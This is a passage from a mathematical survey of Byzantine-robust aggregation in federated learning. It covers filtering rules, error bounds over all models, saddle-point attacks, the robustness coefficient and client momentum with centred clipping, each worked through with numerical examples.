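The gradient with the highest score loses all its weight, so each pass removes at least one gradient. Each pass has to search for a direction again because the attacker can spread its vectors over several directions.

Consider an example with d = 100 and 10,000 clients, where all distances are in units of σ/√n. Honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The malicious tenth of clients send gradients with the same noise but shifted by 5 in one common direction. An honest gradient is about 10 ± 0.7 away from the population gradient and a malicious one about 11.2 away. Many malicious gradients therefore lie within the range of honest distances. Plain averaging would be off by 0.5.

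In the common direction, however, the variance is about 3.25 instead of 1. The average lies at 0.5, so malicious gradients have a mean score of 4.5² + 1 = 21.25 and honest ones 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. The malicious tenth thus has 65% of the total score and accounts for 65% of the weight the first pass removes. As long as the variance is well above its honest level, each pass removes more weight from malicious clients than from honest ones. The filter also removes some honest gradients, but removing a small fraction of them can shift the average by at most the same order, √α.

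The threshold must allow for sampling noise, which can be very large. A hundred honest gradients in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, and each is about 1,000 long. Along any one of them, the sample has a variance of about 1,000²/100 = 10,000, although the true variance is 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore set ξ to the order of

(σ²/n)·( 1 + d·log(d/δ)/(αm) )

where δ is the failure probability. Putting this into √(αξ) gives an error of order (σ/√n)·√(α + d·log(d/δ)/m). The first part is the malicious term and the second is the sampling error.

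### Assumptions, rates and running time

Su and Xu use an earlier version of the filter, which tries to reconstruct each gradient as a mixture of the others and looks for the direction with the largest remaining errors. For a fraction α of at most 1/4, the result is within a constant times √α·s of the average that all m clients would have produced if they were honest. Here s is the largest standard deviation of those m gradients in any direction. Their gradient error at the best model is of order

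√(q/N) + √(d/N), with N = mn

Since q/N = α/n, the first term is √(α/n). Chen and colleagues' geometric median of batches had √(dq/N) instead. When q is at most of order d, the new error has the same order as it would without an attacker.

The theorem assumes noise that is sub-exponential in every direction and a population loss that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). It also requires N to be at least a constant times d²·log⁸(Nd). For a million parameters, d² alone is 10¹² data points, and the logarithmic factor multiplies this by more than 10¹². Su and Xu show that a proof relying on the sample covariance cannot avoid the d² under these assumptions, whereas with sub-Gaussian noise an N of order d would suffice. Their guarantee is therefore relevant to small models with a lot of data. Yin and colleagues obtain the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, in their 2019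 work on saddle points, again for α up to 1/4.

Zhu and colleagues assume only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. They prove several versions of the bound, which differ mainly in how the sampling error depends on d.

| Rule | Gradient error, in units of σ/√n | Malicious fraction covered |
|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | √(αd) + √(d²/m) | below 1/2 |
| Filter, first threshold | √α + √(d²/m) | below 1/2 |
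| Filter, second threshold | √α + √(d·log d/m) | small, exact limit unknown |
| Average within batches, then filter | √α + √(d/m) | small, exact limit unknown |
| Lower bound | √α + √(d/m) | |

The table leaves out constants and a logarithm that comes from covering all models at once. Covering all models also produces the d² in the first two rows, because it makes log(1/δ) about as large as d. A sampling error of √(d·log(1/δ)/m) for one model then becomes √(d²/m), while an error of √((d + log(1/δ))/m) stays at √(d/m). For a single fixed model, the bound for the filter with the first threshold has no factor of d².

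Zhu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of digits and clothes, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Filtering individual updates worked well against every attack they tried, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum each failed against at least one. Filtering batch averages worked less well than filtering individual updates, despite its better rate.

The main obstacle to using the filter is its running time, which Zhu and colleagues give as αm²d³, compared with md for the median. With m = 100 clients, d = 10⁶ parameters and α = 0.1, the filter takes 10²¹ operations and the median takes 10⁸. In their experiments, they avoided this by splitting each layer into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each block separately. A million parameters make 1,000 blocks, and the squared errors of the blocks add up as those of coordinates do, so the malicious term rises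 from √0.1 ≈ 0.3 to √(0.1 · 1,000) = 10.

When there are far fewer clients than parameters, the server can use the m × m matrix of inner products between the centred gradients instead of the d × d covariance matrix. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues and yield the same direction. Computing the inner products takes about m²d operations, or 10¹⁰ in this example, and the server can reuse them in every pass.

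### When filtering pays

Suppose a model has d = 10⁶ parameters with independent noise of equal size, and a fraction α = 0.1 of the clients are malicious. The malicious term, in units of σ/√n, is α√d = 100 for a coordinate-wise rule with light-tailed noise and √α ≈ 0.3 for the filter. The sampling error in the same units is √(d/m) for both, ignoring constants and the extra factors from covering all models.

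| Clients | Sampling error | Total, coordinate-wise rule | Total, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 101 | 1.3 |

With 100 clients, filtering only halves the error bound, even though it almost eliminates the malicious term. With 10,000 clients, it reduces the bound by a factor of eleven. The coordinate-wise malicious term exceeds the sampling error when α√d > √(d/m). The d cancels, so the condition becomes q > √m, the same threshold as in the lower bound for a single parameter. Filtering therefore helps little when the noise is light-tailed and fewer than √m clients are expected to be malicious, regardless of model size.

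For small m, malicious clients can shift the average by more than the filter's malicious term of 0.3, because sampling noise leaves room for them to send large vectors without raising the variance above its honest level. With 100 clients, for example, the honest variance is 10,000, and ten malicious clients can stay within it by all sending the same vector of length 316. This shifts the average by about 32. The bound already covers this shift, which is of order √(αd/m) and so is always below the sampling error.

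Filtering also improves on a coordinate-wise rule only when the noise spreads over many directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient at one data point, the malicious term is about α·√(tr Σ) for a coordinate-wise rule and √(α‖Σ‖) for the filter. The filter's term is smaller when tr Σ/‖Σ‖, the effective number of noisy directions, is greater than 1/α. This ratio is a million in the example above. If the noise in each gradient were identical across coordinates, the ratio would be 1, and the coordinate-wise rule would have the smaller malicious term.

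*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) defines a robust rule by limiting its error in terms of the honest gradients' largest variance in any direction, instead of the usual total variance. This can improve the resulting bound by a factor of up to √d when the noise is nearly equal in all directions.

### A faster filter

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) present RandEigen, a filter whose running time is proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors. They describe it as the first filter with both this speed and an error bound that doesn't depend on the dimension, although Zhu and colleagues had already pointed to two near-linear methods from 2019. RandEigen first multiplies the gradients by a random matrix, which shortens each one to about 100·log d numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. It then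 searches for the direction in which the shortened vectors vary most and removes gradients at random, with a higher probability for those farther from the average in that direction. Its output is the average of the remaining full gradients.

RandEigen also uses no threshold. It stops filtering when the largest variance hardly changes from one pass to the next, after 2αm passes, or when fewer than a fraction 1 − 5α of the gradients remain. This removes the need to know σ and makes attacks such as HiDRA harder, because the attacker can't place its vectors just below a known threshold. Lee and colleagues measured RandEigen as about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times as fast above d = 8,000.

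For a million parameters, the short vectors still have about 1,400 entries, so projecting the vectors of 100 clients takes roughly 1.4·10¹¹ multiplications. Computing all inner products takes fewer, so RandEigen's speed is most useful when there are thousands of clients.

The proven bound is weak. For α up to 1/12, the expected distance from the honest average is at most

√20·(2/α + 2)

times the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any direction. The factor is 116 at α = 1/12 and rises to about 900 at α = 0.01, although fewer malicious clients should do less harm. The standard deviation is that of the actual sample, which for 100 clients and a million parameters is about 100 times the true one. Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which the filter countered ten attacks and remained effective with 20% malicious clients, are better evidence for the method than this bound.

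For Gaussian noise, there is a gap between the filter's √α and the lower bound's α. The Tukey median, which generalizes the median by counting how many points lie on either side of every plane through a candidate, has the best possible malicious term. However, Lee and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large models. The gap matters only if √α exceeds the sampling error √(d/m), which requires more malicious clients than the model has parameters.

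## Carrying the bound through every training round

The error bounds derived so far hold with high probability at a single model w, provided that w does not depend on the data. This condition fails from the second round on, because clients reuse their data and malicious clients influence each new model.

Suppose a bound has an independent 1% chance of failing at each of 1,000 models. The risk is 1% for a model chosen in advance, but the bound will fail at about ten of the models, and an attacker who has seen the data knows which ones. In the early rounds, malicious clients can use their limited influence to steer training towards one of those ten, and the 1% figure doesn't measure how often they succeed.

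Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that, with very high probability, the bound holds at all models at once, so the attacker cannot steer training towards a model where it fails.

### A grid over all models

The proof adds up failure probabilities over a finite grid of models, because there are infinitely many models in total. The grid is enough because neighbouring models have nearly the same gradients. The argument uses the diameter D of the parameter space, which is the largest distance between two models in it, and a constant L̂ that measures how quickly gradients change. If the k-th entry of the gradient at any data point changes by at most Lₖ times the distance between two models, then L̂ = √(L₁² + … + L_d²).

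1. Choose a grid such that every model lies within a distance h of some grid point. At most (1 + D/h)ᵈ points are enough.
2. Apply the one-coordinate bound at each grid point. For the median, the chance term is √(τ/((1 − α)m)), where a larger τ makes failure less likely. Each coordinate then fails with a probability of at most 4·exp(−2τ), and the whole grid with at most 4d·(1 + D/h)ᵈ·exp(−2τ).
3. Extend the bound to any other model w. Between w and the nearest grid point, coordinate k of every honest gradient changes by at most Lₖh, and so does the population gradient. The error in this coordinate therefore grows by at most 2Lₖh, and the error of the whole vector by at most 2L̂h.

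The malicious clients may send completely different values at w and at the grid point, but this does not matter because the median's proof uses nothing about them except their share α.

With h = 1/(nmL̂), the extra error in the third step is 2/(nm), which is negligible next to the sampling error. The grid then has up to (1 + nmL̂D)ᵈ points. To outweigh this number, Yin and colleagues set τ to its logarithm, d·log(1 + nmL̂D). The median's gradient error at every model is then at most

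Δ = C_ε·(V/√n)·( α + √( d·log(1 + nmL̂D)/((1 − α)m) ) + 0.4748·S/√n ) + 2/(nm)

except with a probability of 4d/(1 + nmL̂D)ᵈ. The published version is larger by a factor of √2, which the triangle inequality makes unnecessary.

If nmL̂D is a million, a model with ten parameters needs a grid of 10⁶⁰ points, but the natural logarithm of 10⁶⁰ is only 138. L̂ and D have little effect for the same reason. Making the diameter of the parameter space 1,000 times larger raises the chance term by about 22%.

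Chen and colleagues instead draw nested balls around the best model w* and use a coarser grid for each larger ball, so their bound tightens as w approaches w*.

### How many clients the median's theorem requires

The median's bound holds only if the three terms in its bracket add up to at most 1/2 − ε for some positive ε. This was easy to satisfy for a single model, but the middle term now contains d, so the number of clients needed depends on the size of the model.

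Take d = 10, α = 0.1 and a logarithm of 13.8, which corresponds to nmL̂D of about a million. Even without skewness and with no margin ε, the chance term must not exceed 0.4:

√(138/(0.9m)) ≤ 0.4, so m ≥ 138/(0.9 · 0.16) ≈ 960

At this limit C_ε is infinite, so a useful bound requires more clients. The last column of the table accounts for normal noise with 1,000 data points per client and for ε = 1/6, where C_ε is about 4. The logarithm stays at 13.8 throughout.

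| Parameters | Clients, without skewness or margin | Clients, with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 350 |
| 10 | 960 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 96,000 | 350,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 million | 350 million |

Part of this requirement comes from an extremely cautious choice of τ, which makes the theorem's failure probability about 4·10⁻⁵⁹ for ten parameters. Accepting a failure probability of 1% would allow τ to be nearly halved and reduce the number of clients needed from 960 to about 510. The requirement would still grow in proportion to d. Even when every client is honest, the published condition requires about 55 clients per parameter.

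No federated system that trains a neural network comes close to this, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such systems. The median still clearly improved accuracy when Yin and colleagues tested it with a convolutional network and ten machines.

The condition reflects a real effect. In the linear regression example from the section on noise, a client's noise in one coordinate is a linear function of w − w* plus a constant. If the model has more parameters than there are clients, there is usually a model at which this noise has the same positive value for every client. Every honest client's number is then too high, and a proof that counts how many of them lie on each side of the true value fails. But the shared error need not be large. For d well above m, and leaving out the constant, it is about √(d/(nm)) times the distance from w*. The plain average has an error of the same size at its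 worst model, even without an attacker. A proof that measured deviations instead of counting clients might therefore cover large models too.

The trimmed mean's proof does measure deviations, and its theorem has no condition that links m to d. It requires only α ≤ β ≤ 1/2 − ε. The cost of covering all models appears in the bound instead, which is of order

(vd/ε)·( β/√n + 1/√(nm) )·√(log(nmL̂D))

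For ten parameters and 3,500 clients with 1,000 data points each, with σ = v = 1 and β = α = 0.1, the full formulas give a gradient error of about 0.98 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median.

The trimmed mean's bound holds for large models but is too loose to be useful. With a million parameters, 100 clients and 1,000 data points per client, Bernstein's inequality is far into its exponential-tail regime and the bound is about 22 million, while an honest client's gradient is typically only about 32 away from the population gradient.

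### From gradient error to model error

Once a bound Δ holds at every model, the rest of the analysis is deterministic. The server runs gradient descent with an error of at most Δ in each step, and the analysis does not depend on which aggregation rule produced that error or how the attacker behaves.

The effect of the error depends on the shape of the population loss F. Let L_F be a constant such that the gradient of F differs between any two models by at most L_F times the distance between them. The step size is η = 1/L_F. If a step takes the model outside the parameter space, the server moves it to the nearest point in the space. Since the space is convex and contains w*, this never increases the model's distance to w*.

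F is strongly convex with constant λ if it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction. The loss at a single data point does not have to be strongly convex. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the best model after one step is at most

‖w − η∇F(w) − w*‖ + η·‖g(w) − ∇F(w)‖

The first part is the result of an exact gradient step, which shrinks the distance by a factor of at least 1 − λ/(L_F + λ). The second part is at most Δ/L_F. Repeating this for T rounds gives

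‖wᵀ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L_F + λ))ᵀ·‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 2Δ/λ

where wᵀ is the model after T rounds. The last term is the sum of all the errors. Each round adds Δ/L_F, and later rounds shrink what earlier ones added, so the total is at most Δ/L_F · (L_F + λ)/λ = Δ/λ + Δ/L_F. This is no more than 2Δ/λ because λ cannot exceed L_F.

The effect of the starting point decays exponentially, but the 2Δ/λ term remains however long training lasts. This term is large when λ is small, because when the loss curves only slightly, even a small gradient error can hold the model far from the minimum. An attacker can force an error half that large. If F(w) = λw²/2 and the aggregated gradient is always too low by Δ, training settles at w = Δ/λ instead of the minimum at w = 0.

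In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the gradient error has a fixed part and a part that grows with the distance from w*. The growing part only slows convergence, provided it is too small to cancel the progress of an exact step, and the final distance from w* is proportional to the fixed part. In a regression problem with λ = L_F = 1 and their step size of 1/2, the growing part can be at most about 0.27 times the distance from w*.

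For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the model can drift. If F is completely flat around w*, nothing pulls the model back, and each round can move it a further Δ/L_F away. The guarantee therefore concerns the loss, and it applies after a fixed number of rounds. It rests on an inequality that holds for every F, convex or not:

F(w′) ≤ F(w) − ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L_F) + Δ²/(2L_F)

where w′ is the model after a step from w. The loss falls as long as the population gradient is longer than Δ. In a convex problem, the excess loss F(w) − F(w*) is at most ‖∇F(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, so a high loss implies a long gradient and further progress. If R is the initial distance from w*, Yin and colleagues' proof gives an excess loss of at most 16RΔ + Δ²/(2L_F) after L_F·R/Δ rounds. During that time, the model drifts to a distance of at most 2R, so the parameter space must extend that far.

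For a non-convex loss, such as that of a neural network, a small gradient no longer implies a low loss. Summing the inequality over T rounds bounds only the average squared norm of the population gradient, by 2L_F·(F(w⁰) − F(w*))/T + Δ². Once T is large enough that the first term is at most Δ², the gradient norm is at most √2·Δ in at least one round.

The server cannot identify that round because it does not have access to the population gradient. It can instead keep the model with the shortest aggregated gradient, which is at most (√2 + 1)·Δ long. The population gradient at that model is at most Δ longer, so its length is at most about 3.4Δ.

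The table shows the three results for L_F = 1 and Δ = 0.01. In the first two rows, training starts at a distance of 10 from the best model, and in the third it starts with an excess loss of 1.

| Population loss | Rounds | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, λ = 0.1 | 44 | Distance from the best model at most 0.4 |
| Convex | 1,000 | Excess loss at most 1.6 |
| Non-convex | 20,000 | Gradient at most 0.014 long in some round |

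In the first row, further training lowers the limit to 0.2. In the third, halving Δ multiplies the number of rounds by four.

### Saddle points that look like minima

When the gradient is small, the model may be near a minimum, or it may be near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Ordinary gradient descent almost never stays at a saddle point, because any deviation in a downhill direction grows with each step. Yin and colleagues showed in 2019 that malicious clients can stop this growth.

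Their first example is the loss F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which has one parameter. It has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0, which plays the role of the saddle. The gradient is w³ − w, and its size is at most Δ when w is between −Δ and Δ. An aggregated gradient of zero is therefore within the error bound in that interval, and an attacker who can produce it stops the training there. With Δ = 0.1, the model stays at a loss of about 0.25, while the lowest possible loss is 0. For the convex loss (w − 1)², the same attack can stop the model only within 0.05 of the minimum, where the loss is at most 0.0025. A smaller Δ makes training less likely to start in the interval around 0, but it does not reduce the loss of a model stuck there.

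The usual remedy is to move the model by a small random amount. The second example shows why this can fail. Suppose that near a saddle point the loss is w₁²/2 − c·w₂²/2, so it falls as the model moves away from the saddle along w₂. The gradient component in that direction has size c·|w₂|. The attacker can cancel this component wherever |w₂| is at most Δ/c. Where |w₂| is strictly smaller than Δ/c, the attacker can even reverse it and pull the model back towards the saddle, which then looks like a local minimum to the server.

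If the random move is at most Δ/c long, the model never escapes. A random point in a disc of radius 4Δ/c still lands in the strip about 31% of the time, so the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is about 1 in 100,000.

Yin and colleagues' algorithm ByzantinePGD (Byzantine perturbed gradient descent) therefore uses larger moves and several attempts.

1. The server runs gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule until the aggregated gradient is at most 3Δ long.
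2. It moves the model to a random point in a ball around its current position. The radius of the ball is proportional to Δ^(3/5).
3. It runs a limited number of further gradient steps. If the model travels a set distance, proportional to Δ^(2/5), the server concludes that it has left a saddle point and returns to the first step.
4. If the model does not travel that far, the server goes back to the original position and tries another random move. After a set number of failures, it returns the original position as the result.

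The algorithm measures distance rather than the decrease in loss because the server would otherwise also need a robust way to collect loss values. It also requires that the attacker cannot predict the random moves. This attacker is weaker than the one Chen and colleagues consider, who knows all the server's random numbers.

With high probability, the population gradient at the output has norm at most 4Δ, and the downward curvature in any direction is at most of order Δ^(2/5), up to a logarithm and a factor of d^(1/5). The exponent matches the strip in the second example. At a curvature of Δ^(2/5), the strip has a half-width of Δ/Δ^(2/5) = Δ^(3/5), the same order as the random move. Larger moves would get past wider strips, but they could raise the loss by more than the escape would lower it. Up to a logarithm, the number of rounds is of order 1/Δ², the same as for finding a small gradient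 alone.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with access only to gradients with error Δ can guarantee a gradient shorter than Δ/2 or a downward curvature below √Δ/2. Their bound on gradient length therefore has the best possible order. It is an open question whether their bound on curvature can be improved from Δ^(2/5) to Δ^(1/2).

The constants are far too large for practical use, and Yin and colleagues did not try to reduce them. The curvature limit is

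1900·(√ρ + L_F)·Δ^(2/5)·d^(1/5)·log(10/Δ)

where ρ limits how fast the curvature of F changes. If ρ = L_F = 1, no direction can curve downwards by more than 1 anyway. With ten parameters, the limit falls below 1 only when Δ is below about 6·10⁻¹⁴. The theorem explains how the required size of the random moves depends on Δ, but it does not certify that a trained network has reached a minimum.

### Aggregating only once

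Every round requires communication, which is slow for phones and uses a lot of their resources. A server can avoid nearly all of it by letting each client train a complete model on its own data and then taking the coordinate-wise median of these models. Yin and colleagues show that for some problems this method has the same error rate as median-based gradient descent, α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n.

The analysis needs no grid because the server aggregates only once. The honest models are independent of one another and of anything the attacker sent before. The condition on the number of clients becomes

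α + √( log(nmd)/(2(1 − α)m) ) + C̃/√n ≤ 1/2 − ε

where C̃ measures how far the distribution of a local model is from normal. The second term now contains only the logarithm of d. Leaving out C̃ and the margin, with α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, about 46 clients are enough for ten parameters and about 88 for a million.

However, C̃ depends strongly on the dimension d. For linear regression with ten parameters, standard normal features, label noise of variance 1 and a true model of zero, the explicit formula in Yin and colleagues' appendix makes C̃ at least 460. The proof no longer requires many clients, but each client then needs more than 1.3 million data points to satisfy the condition, however many clients there are. Since C̃ grows at least as fast as d², the required number of points per client grows at least as fast as d⁴.

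The theorem is also limited to quadratic losses, as in linear regression. For such a loss, the best local model has an explicit formula in terms of averages over the client's data, and a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem for functions of averages shows that the model's distribution is close to normal. Other losses generally have no such formula. Yin and colleagues still tested the method on logistic regression for handwritten digits, with ten machines, one of which trained on random labels. Averaging the models gave 83.7% accuracy and taking their median gave 89.0%, compared with 91.8% for averaging without an attack.

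A client with fewer data points than parameters usually cannot train a useful model alone, whatever the loss function. Phones typically hold little data, so Chen and colleagues reject one-round methods. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, add that simple averaging of local models often performs poorly for nonlinear models.

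Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise that takes a few rounds and works for convex losses. One machine, which must be honest, acts as the server and has data of its own. In each round it takes the median or trimmed mean h of all gradients at the current model wᵗ, and then chooses the next model by minimizing

f₁(w) − (∇f₁(wᵗ) − h)·w

where f₁ is the average loss on its own data. They also allow an added penalty, for example one that favours models with many zero parameters. Without a penalty, the gradient of this expression at wᵗ is exactly h, so the robust gradient sets the direction. The machine's own data determine how far to go. For a quadratic loss, the step is h multiplied by the inverse of the local curvature matrix, which avoids the slow progress of plain gradient descent in shallow directions.

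Up to logarithmic factors, the error rates depend on α, n and m in the same way as those of Yin and colleagues' gradient descent. The basic version requires the curvature of f₁ to be close to that of the population loss, so the honest machine needs enough data. A second version relaxes this requirement by adding a proximal term, which keeps each new model close to the previous one.

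## Working with minibatches and a variance bound alone

The bounds so far assume that each honest client uses all n of its data points in every round. To save time, clients usually draw a new random minibatch of b points each round and send the average gradient over those points. This average is noisier because b is smaller than n. In the example with 100 parameters, an honest gradient computed from 1,000 points is typically 0.32 away from the population gradient, while one computed from a minibatch of 25 is typically 2 away.

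The noise is also new in every round. If clients never reuse data, as Blanchard and colleagues assumed, the proof needs a bound at only one model, not over a grid of models.

Analyses of this setting usually assume only that an honest client's message gᵢ(w) is correct on average and that its variance is limited:

E‖gᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ σ²

In this section, σ² refers to the whole vector that one client sends, so it is at most V²/b.

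### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe an aggregation rule by a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, for any m vectors and any set S of m − q of them,

‖output − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The honest clients are one such set. The squared distance between the output and the honest average is therefore at most κ times the honest vectors' mean squared spread. The inequality has to hold for every set S because the server does not know which clients are honest. It involves no probability, so the noise assumption enters only when we bound the spread.

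No rule can have a κ below q/(m − 2q). Suppose the server receives 90 zeros and ten ones, with m = 100 and q = 10. If the ones are malicious, the honest clients agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. But the malicious clients may have sent ten of the zeros. The honest average is then 1/9 and the honest variance is 8/81, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/81, which is 0.125 times the variance and equals q/(m − 2q).

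The table lists the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove. Their version of Krum leaves out the q most distant vectors instead of q + 1.

| Rule | κ | m = 100, q = 10 | m = 100, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6·q/(m − 2q)·(1 + q/(m − 2q)) | 0.84 | 0.062 |
| Median | 4·(1 + q/(m − 2q))² | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Geometric median | 4·(1 + q/(m − 2q))² | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Krum | 6·(1 + q/(m − 2q)) | 6.8 | 6.1 |
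| Lower limit | q/(m − 2q) | 0.125 | 0.010 |

The trimmed mean is in fact better than its entry. It is enough to look at one coordinate, because both sides of the definition add up over coordinates. As shown earlier, the worst attack makes the trimmed mean with β = α average all honest numbers except the q lowest. Suppose we remove a fraction p of some numbers with standard deviation s, and the removed numbers lie r below the mean on average. The others then lie rp/(1 − p) above it on average, so the variance is at least

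p·r² + (1 − p)·(rp/(1 − p))² = r²·p/(1 − p)

The removal therefore shifts the average by at most s·√(p/(1 − p)), where s is the standard deviation. With p = q/(m − q), the squared shift is at most q/(m − 2q) times the variance, so the trimmed mean matches the lower limit exactly.

The other three rules (the median, the geometric median and Krum) cannot come close to it when q is small. Suppose 45 honest clients send −1, while the other 45 honest clients and all ten malicious clients send 1. All three rules return 1, although the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Allouah and colleagues use this example to show that κ is at least 1/3 for these rules even with only one malicious client.

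Small minibatches can cause the same problem without any attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest clients each used a minibatch of one image. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, but the trimmed mean was not limited to that level. Most gradients came from those two digits, and the other three rules treated the rest as outliers.

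### Why a variance bound gives an error of order √α·σ

If the honest clients' noise is independent, their mean squared spread is at most σ² in expectation. The definition of κ then gives

E‖g(w) − honest average‖² ≤ κσ²

With the lowest possible κ, the typical error is at most √(α/(1 − 2α))·σ, which is of order √α·σ. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, this bound is 0.35σ. The honest average is about 0.11σ away from the population gradient, but this distance shrinks as more clients join.

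No rule that relies on the variance alone can improve on this order. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with a rare-value distribution like the one in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound. Suppose each honest value is 4.6σ with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is σ and the mean is 0.23σ. In about 99% of rounds, at most ten of 100 honest clients send the large value, so ten malicious clients could produce the same numbers when the true mean is 0. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.11σ in one of the two cases. For a general α, the rare value has probability α/2, and the two means are about σ·√(α/2) apart.

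Lighter tails would reduce the order to nearly α, as the comparison of noise classes showed, but a lower order does not guarantee a smaller bound at moderate values of α. In the one-coordinate example with 1,000 points per client, an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the malicious term from the variance alone is 0.35 · 0.032 ≈ 0.011, compared with 0.054 in the published sub-exponential bound for the trimmed mean. With 10,000 clients, the sub-exponential term is smaller only when fewer than about 0.4% of the clients are malicious. However, the sub-exponential bound holds with 99% probability, while the variance gives only a bound on the expected squared error.

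### Attacks that persist over steps

Honest noise changes direction from round to round, so much of it cancels out over time, but a malicious client can push in the same direction every round. Suppose the loss is nearly flat in some direction, and the honest average has noise of 0.11σ there. Over 10,000 rounds, the noise adds up to about 11σ times the step size, while a steady push of 0.05σ per round adds up to 500σ times the step size.

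Attacks published in 2019 and 2020 work this way, with perturbations small enough to hide among the honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a large class of defences, those that are permutation-invariant, cannot stop these attacks. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when the messages within each round are shuffled among the clients. Every rule in the previous sections has this property when the server applies it to each round separately. Adding momentum on the server after aggregation does not change this, because the server still ignores which client sent each message.

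The proof compares two learning problems with a single parameter.

1. In the first problem, all clients are honest. Each sends λw − σ/√p with a small probability p and λw otherwise. The population gradient is λw − σ√p, and the best model is w = σ√p/λ.
2. In the second problem, every honest client always sends λw, so the best model is w = 0. In each round, malicious clients send λw − σ/√p as often as honest clients would have done in the first problem.

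The server receives the same collection of messages in both problems unless the unusual value would have come from more than q clients in some round. Setting p = α/6 gives an expected excess loss of order ασ²/λ in at least one of the two problems, however the server combines the messages. The theorem requires αm ≥ 4(1 + log T), where T is the number of rounds, so for 1,000 rounds there must be at least 32 malicious clients.

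The condition is stricter than necessary. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and p = 0.03, the probability that more than ten clients would send the unusual value in a given round is about 0.0002. This never happens in roughly 80% of 1,000-round runs. The two best models are 0.17σ/λ apart, and the server cannot determine which is right.

A server that keeps track of clients could tell the two problems apart, because in the first the unusual value comes from different clients each round, while in the second it always comes from the same ten. Tracking clients only helps if the attacker controls a fixed set of them. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the set can change every round, as in Chen and colleagues' setup, the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

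### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to let each client average its own gradients over time. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, honest client i sends

uᵢ ← (1 − a)·uᵢ + a·gᵢ

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The server aggregates these vectors with a robust rule and takes a step as usual. With a = 1, there is no momentum.

A gradient that is k rounds old has weight a(1 − a)ᵏ. The squares of these weights add up to a/(2 − a), so if the model does not change, the variance of an honest client's message is multiplied by this factor. But a constant push from a malicious client does not shrink. With a = 0.01, a push of size σ is 14 times the standard deviation of an honest message. The table shows the effect for a rule with κ = 0.125.

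| a | Spread of honest messages | Limit on the rule's typical error | Average age of the gradients, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.35σ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23σ | 0.081σ | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.071σ | 0.025σ | 99 |

The last column is the cost of momentum. Old gradients belong to old models, so the average lags behind the current gradient, and this bias grows as a gets smaller. For momentum on a single honest client, Karimireddy and colleagues derive a recursion for the squared error. When a is small, the error settles at no more than about

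2aσ² + 4·(L_F·η/a)²·‖u‖²

where L_F limits how quickly the population gradient changes, as before. The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the squared bias. Reducing a tenfold without changing the step size η would make the squared bias 100 times as large. Their theorem therefore sets a = 8·L_F·η, so stronger momentum requires smaller steps.

The theorem covers non-convex losses and any rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times α times the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors. A rule with κ of order α satisfies this. If we choose η suitably, the average of E‖∇F(w)‖² over T rounds is of order

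σ·√( (1/m + α)/T )

up to factors that depend on the loss. The bound tends to zero as training continues, even with a constant fraction of malicious clients. The attack slows training down but no longer sets a floor on the error. With 100 clients, ten malicious ones raise 1/m + α from 0.01 to 0.11, so the same guarantee takes eleven times as many rounds.

Constants make the slowdown larger. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar theorem in terms of κ, and its leading term is proportional to

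√( (1728κ + 288/(m − q))/T )

For κ = 0.125, the guarantee requires 76 times as many rounds as without an attack. With the κ proven for the geometric median, it requires about 3,000 times as many.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a version that corrects part of the bias. Its bound on the squared gradient falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

Their own aggregation rule, centred clipping, starts from the previous round's result v and updates it to

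v + (1/m)·Σᵢ (uᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

So no client can move the result by more than τ/m. If the server repeated this update with a fixed τ until the result stopped changing, it would get the output of Zhao and colleagues' Huber-loss aggregator. One update is enough if the starting point is good, and the last round's result is usually a good starting point because momentum changes slowly. The proven constant is poor. With α = 0.1 and no momentum, the bound allows a typical error of about 28σ, compared with 0.35σ for the trimmed mean.

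Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on the CIFAR-10 image data set with 25 clients, five of them malicious in most tests. Momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules they compared, and centred clipping was the most accurate in almost every case.

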